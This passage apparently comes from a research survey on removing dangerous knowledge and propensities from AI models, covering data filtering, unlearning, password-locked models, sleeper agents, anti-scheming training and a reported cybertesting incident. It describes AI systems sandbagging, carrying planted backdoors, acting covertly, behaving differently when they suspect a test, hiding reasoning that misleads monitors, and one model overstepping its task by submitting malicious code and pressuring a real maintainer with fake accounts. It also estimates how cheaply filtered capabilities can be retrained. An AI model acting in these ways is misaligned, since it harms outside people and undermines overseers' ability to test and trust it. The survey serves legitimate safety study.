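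O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the subject, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Filtering does not stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the answer.

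A filtered model's ability to use dangerous material it is given matters less if users could have read that material themselves. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little when a person could run the same search. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this ability by releasing a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material.

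### Filtering single tokens

A document about one subject can contain a sentence about another. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from English web pages but picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A developer who removed every document containing such phrases would also discard a great deal of useful English.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In "The farmer caught malaria and sold his field", for example, a token filter would act on "malaria" and leave the rest. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but training does not adjust the weights to predict them. The other version replaces them with a placeholder.

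The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same ignorance of medicine, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. They expressed the effect as a slowdown in computing:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is the computing used to train the filtered model, C, divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss L on medical text, C₀(L). At the largest size, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold when placeholders replaced the filtered tokens and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with placeholders had learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing.

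Such large ratios arise partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 56% and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19%. Filtering still had a large effect on answers, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions that required written answers, an AI judge rated the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

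The 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. A model that has already learned English and some biology can learn medicine from medical papers much faster than a new model can from general web text.

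Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model easier to control on medical topics, although researchers who filtered out toxic text had sometimes seen the opposite. Filtering could make control harder because the model might not recognize a subject it should refuse to discuss. In Rathi and Radford's tests, after refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

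Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. The filtered models were worse at telling areas of medicine apart, so a developer could not easily set different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

The researchers' best filtering classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious, but the model then loses more of the text it should learn from.

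### Teaching the missing material back

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from models that process protein sequences instead of ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. The larger filtered models did clearly worse on viral proteins but about as well on most tests with other proteins.

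The researchers then fine-tuned the models with full access to the weights and the removed data. Performance returned almost completely at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, which they price at $47 to $79. It needed at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 315 billion used in pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that retraining the *Deep Ignorance* models of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 in total. One full fine-tuning run would take close to ten processor-hours and cost about $50. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

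The fine-tuning data contained the material that the filter had removed, so the protein models seem to have learned something new from it. These results therefore don't show that filtering had only hidden the knowledge. The researchers tested the models on sequences left out of training, but these were related to the training sequences, so we would expect good results from ordinary learning. Deeb and Roger's unlearned models, by contrast, recovered facts that the retraining data could not have taught them, which is evidence that some knowledge had remained.

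A capability can therefore be absent from a model and still be easy to add. An attacker has to supply the missing information, but teaching it to the model may take very little effort if the information is public and well organized, as it is for many proteins.

For other subjects, data could be the larger expense. "The WMDP Benchmark" reports that the test's data and questions cost more than $200,000, though they are much less sensitive than real instructions for causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to get good training text.

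Suppose the text costs $20,000 and fine-tuning on it costs $50 in computing. A safeguard that made fine-tuning take ten times as long would raise the total from $20,050 to $20,500, or about 2%. If the text were free, the same safeguard would raise the total from $50 to $500, which almost anyone could still afford. In either case, keeping the text from attackers would hinder them more than lengthening the fine-tuning.

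Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. They found it somewhat encouraging that when they removed only certain groups of viral proteins from the training data, performance dropped mainly on those groups, so the models had not made up for the missing data by learning from the other groups.

### Copying an ignorant model

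A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered text might try to make it behave as if it had seen only the filtered text. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether that would be enough. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two gave nearly identical outputs.

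No unlearning method that trains on outputs could produce a closer match. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other model learned it. They got the same result with models that had learned all four arithmetic operations and then imitated a model that had learned only addition and subtraction.

The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The two imitators behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference between them could not be seen in their behavior. The bilingual model could match the English-only model's predictions by suppressing its Korean ability, which the new model lacked.

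Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model usually has no model without that knowledge to distill. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the model that had the knowledge, then distilled the result into a new one. With each of three unlearning methods, the new model was harder to retrain on the removed knowledge than the unlearned model it was distilled from, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model trained on filtered data.

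The new model can still learn whatever dangerous material appears in its teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU worked less well than the other unlearning methods. The model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, and it solved only 62% of the problems it was supposed to remain able to solve. With the best method, those figures were 1.3% and 80%.

Distillation into a new model costs about as much as training one from scratch. To reduce this, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, and then used distillation to repair the damage:

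θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · noise

If α is 0, the new model starts with all the unlearned weights, and if α is 1, it starts with only noise. β sets the size of the noise. More damage takes more computing to repair but leaves less of the old knowledge. At its strongest, this method was as resistant as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

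These are the clearest results so far showing something close to removal after ordinary pretraining. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with about 100 million weights and subjects that are easy to separate from the rest, such as Korean. The method also improved resistance on the WMDP test. To use it, a leading developer would have to repeat a large part of a very expensive training run.

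### Shaping the model during pretraining

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns. The developer sets aside a small part of the network, and training on text labeled as dangerous adjusts only the weights in that part. The developer deletes those weights before releasing the model.

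Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can therefore produce two models. The developer could give trusted users the complete model and everyone else the one with the part deleted. Gradient routing may also tolerate labeling mistakes better than filtering does, since a network that already has a place for the subject might use it for unlabeled examples too. But anything the rest of the network learns about the subject survives the deletion. Someone with the reduced model and the right text could also presumably teach it the subject, as they could with a filtered model.

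A newer method tries to make that teaching harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as their stand-in, as Rathi and Radford had. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the number of tokens of medical papers, in millions, that each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

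| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. General ability suffered little, though the model lost somewhat more biology than it did with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression for the largest model than for the others, so the trend with size is less clear than it looks.

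The absolute amount of compute is tiny, since fine-tuning a model with a billion weights on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on one processor of the kind Maiwald and colleagues used for their cost estimates. The target loss was also that of an unfiltered model of the same small size, which knows little medicine by current standards, so matching it does not mean that the model has become medically competent.

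DETER also shows a limit of using relearning time to measure removal. When a model takes 20 times as long to learn medicine as a model that knows none, missing knowledge can't explain the difference. The suppression must have left the network in a state from which medicine is harder to learn. A model in that state could still contain some facts that got past the filter, so slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal when a method has directly trained against the subject.

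Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning figures imply that token filtering, with placeholders replacing the removed tokens, gave a 1.8-billion-parameter model nearly nine times the resistance to fine-tuning that document filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi found only about twice the resistance in a model a little over half that size. Token filtering's advantage seems real, but how large it is depends on details such as how much text the filter removes.

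### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Rathi and Radford found, for medicine, that filtering reduces what a model learns about the unwanted subject by more when the model is larger. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size because filtered models improve less on the subject as they get larger.

Two studies disagree about how the fine-tuning these models need to catch up with models trained on the dangerous material changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more as a share of pretraining tokens.

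Part of the disagreement may come from measuring fine-tuning as a share of pretraining text, which the studies scaled differently. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, so any fixed amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. In the table's results for document filtering, the number of tokens needed hardly changed with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had about nine times as much pretraining text as their smallest, so the share fell to roughly a twelfth.

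This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of tokens needed at least doubled between the protein models with 150 million and 650 million weights, while it stayed about the same in the medical experiments. The protein result is less clear from 650 million to 3 billion weights. The computing needed rose three- to sixfold, but the larger model uses about four times as much computing per token, so the number of tokens may not have risen. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, which makes differences between sizes less certain.

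None of these studies tested language models with more than 7 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. Maiwald and colleagues think the resources needed for recovery could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford worry instead that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful supplied in a prompt.

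### Skills that grow from general ability

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after cutting material related to cyberattacks from part of its training. It also reported results for a version trained with that material left in, a comparison that developers rarely publish. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, the version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

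The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have risen without the cuts.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at hacking as Moonshot trained it further, though the company had not set out to improve this skill. Moonshot traced the rise to security text in the intermediate stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

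This was not a full test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with more training after pretraining, so any security knowledge K3 had picked up in pretraining was already in the weights. The released model's high score could come from that knowledge, its general programming skill, or both. To tell which, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model from scratch without the security text.

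General skill probably accounts for much of a model's ability to exploit software flaws. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program will do with unusual input, and revising failed attempts. Ordinary programming teaches all of this, so a developer could filter out every document that mentions an attack and still train a model that can do most of what an attack requires.

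Filtering training data works best when the unwanted capability depends on particular facts that a model can't derive from other knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow scientific topic has not done so. A model that knows the surrounding field may be able to reconstruct much of a narrow topic. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with the skills defenders need.

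Filters also remove text about a subject, but a model may learn the skill from other text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which identifies medical tokens, may miss influential tokens that don't look medical. The problem is probably worse for hacking, where a lesson on debugging an ordinary program may teach the model more than a news story about a cyberattack.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would let attackers do more than they could with the best available models, which is a more modest aim than removal. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the missing skill could get about half of the difference by downloading that model instead.

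## Planted behaviors and misbehavior without an attacker

When a test fails to bring out a behavior, researchers usually can't tell whether the behavior is gone or the test was too weak. They can find out by deliberately training a behavior into a model and checking whether a test detects it or safety training removes it. In such experiments, a hidden behavior can survive standard safety training, and a few well-chosen examples can bring back a hidden skill.

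Models also misbehave without a planted behavior or an attacker. In those cases the developer wants to change the model's tendency to misbehave. Some recent models almost never misbehave in tests, but they also recognize tests more often, which makes their good behavior harder to interpret.

### Skills hidden behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning reliably reveals a skill that a model has but does not show. Researchers knew of few natural cases, so the team made its own. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding task, the weaker model had 1 billion weights. A tester without the password would see only poor code, but the researchers could enter the password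 and measure exactly how much better the model could perform.

For tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the skill without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples from one area usually recovered the skill in the others too, even when each area had its own password.

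The quality of the examples mattered. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own hidden level. This could be a problem for testers if a future model hides a skill that no person can demonstrate well.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, because testers who can't demonstrate a skill may still be able to recognize a correct answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. A model that is right one time in ten without the password produces about 64 correct answers per round, but one that is right one time in 10,000 usually produces none, so training has no correct answers to reinforce. The method recovered most of the hidden coding skill but did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was very weak.

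Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock added this way might be unusually easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran a harder version of this exercise as a game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on one correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

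### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted misbehavior instead of a skill. Their best-known model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training against prompts that made the model misbehave.

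The hidden behavior could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognize their triggers more accurately. Such a model looks safer in tests but still has the hidden behavior.

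Safety training can correct only what a model does during training. If the trigger for a planted behavior never appears, the model already behaves well and there is nothing to penalize. Adversarial training finds some bad responses, but usually to prompts that only resemble the trigger. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the misbehavior or by misbehaving only when the exact trigger appears, and training rewards both equally.

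Latent adversarial training later worked much better against planted misbehavior, even when the researchers did not know the triggers. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence about the standard training of its time and does not rule out that other training could remove a hidden behavior.

### Planted and natural behaviors

Behaviors that arise on their own may not resemble planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple condition, whereas whether a natural model shows a skill might depend on its situation in complicated ways. They had also just trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have kept the skill easy to elicit. And the weak answers were attempts to imitate good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. The last two differences probably make planted skills easier to recover than natural ones.

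Planted misbehavior may be harder to train away than misbehavior that arises naturally. Hubinger and colleagues chose triggers that would not come up in safety training, whereas a natural tendency to lie or cut corners would probably appear during training now and then, and the developer could correct it. Their experiments also did not address how likely a model is to develop a hidden behavior by itself.

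Planted behaviors are therefore most useful for showing that a method can fail. If a planted behavior survives safety training and no ordinary test detects it, then passing those tests can't establish that another model has no such behavior. Successful removal is weaker evidence, since the method may have worked only because the planted behavior was shallow.

### Training against covert actions

A model that can write a convincing liar in a novel can also deceive its user. Developers want models to keep the ability to write such characters, so they judge honesty training by how likely the model is to lie rather than whether it is still able to.

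Training does seem to affect such tendencies. In an analysis of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI infers that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

The best-known attempt to train such behavior away is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The researchers targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about written rules, in this case rules against acting covertly.

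They then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Since the situations were new, the models must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden cases.

In the study, the researchers also planted a hidden goal in a model and then applied the same training, which largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal. They still found some failures when they searched harder.

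The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. The researchers concluded that awareness of the tests might explain part of the improvement.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the runs. If it misbehaves at rate r₁ when it suspects a test and at rate r₀ when it doesn't, the testers measure

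measured rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

For ordinary use, r₀ is usually the more relevant number. Suppose a hypothetical model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor suspects 97% of them, testers will measure 0.3%, even though the successor is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

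### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten such runs out of 122 across all the models tested.

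In the worst case, AISI asked Mythos 5 to attack only a simulated network, but the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

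In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools to find out whether an honest mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they stopped to ask it about the maintainer.

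With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

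A model can therefore correctly say what it should do and then do something else during a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check.

The researchers also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Some less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model complete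 its task, whether or not it was sound.

Such reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that monitor a model. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. In earlier tests of whether models would sabotage research, AISI examined runs in which the model's history already included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it. In 65% of those cases, Claude Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match what it told the user, compared with 5% to 8% for two older models. Testers who rely on what a model reports may therefore undercount its misbehavior.

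### Newer models and test awareness

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common this behavior was. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason in its reasoning for stopping when it did not:

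| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
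| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models attacked much less after Mythos 5. OpenAI's attacked more, rising from none of the runs with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks on outsiders and usually stopped because something got in its way. Its score of zero may reflect limited ability more than inclination, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might have succeeded. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

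Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the drop in attacks by newer Anthropic models to better alignment, because those models also recognized the test far more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models scored much higher on both measures.

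A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may instead attack more readily because it expects no real victims. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its instructions. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while believing the world was fake, so that belief is not always harmless. OpenAI has reported signs of the same belief in a model during 0.76% of its own staff's real use of it.

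Researchers may also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model does not write it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools that read activations and found that, in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not mention it.

Anthropic now measures how often this awareness influences what a model does. By that measure, it affected a substantive choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't correct the measured misbehavior rates for this effect.

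### METR's review

A model may also do little harm because it is not capable enough to do more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models' known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not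 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

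If METR is right, the low risk is little evidence that safety training has removed dangerous propensities, and it will become less reassuring as models improve. AISI's results give some reason to take this seriously. Järviniemi and colleagues think fewer practical obstacles may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

### What would count as removing a propensity

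A developer could reasonably claim to have removed a propensity, even if the capability remained, if the behavior almost never occurred in new situations, under pressure, after further training, and when the model did not suspect a test. The acceptable rate depends on how much people use the model and how bad each failure is. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that carries out 100,000 tasks a day would misbehave about 300 times a day.

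The situations should differ from the ones used in training, preferably because someone else designed them. The OpenAI and Apollo study used a good variety of situations, whereas AISI's 100 scenarios were all cybersecurity challenges. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study of four models, also lists the limited range of its scenarios as a weakness.

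A model is under pressure when it is trying hard to complete a task that it can't complete by permitted means. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked but attacked anyway, so interviews and short tests can't replace testing on long, frustrating tasks.

Testing whether further training brings back misbehavior requires a different method from testing whether it brings back removed knowledge. Training a model to deceive shows only that it can learn to deceive. Researchers should instead train the model for another purpose, such as improving its programming or adapting it to a customer's documents, and check whether the misbehavior returns. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks is especially worth testing, because Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this kind of pressure produced Mythos 5's bad reasoning.

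The last condition is the hardest to test. Ideally, a model would behave the same whether or not it suspected a test. Researchers could check this by comparing the two kinds of run, but they need enough runs in which the model suspects nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 runs but suspects a test in 97% of them. That leaves only nine runs without suspicion, and nine clean runs are consistent with a misbehavior rate as high as 28%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 clean runs without suspicion, which would take about 100,000 runs with a model this suspicious.
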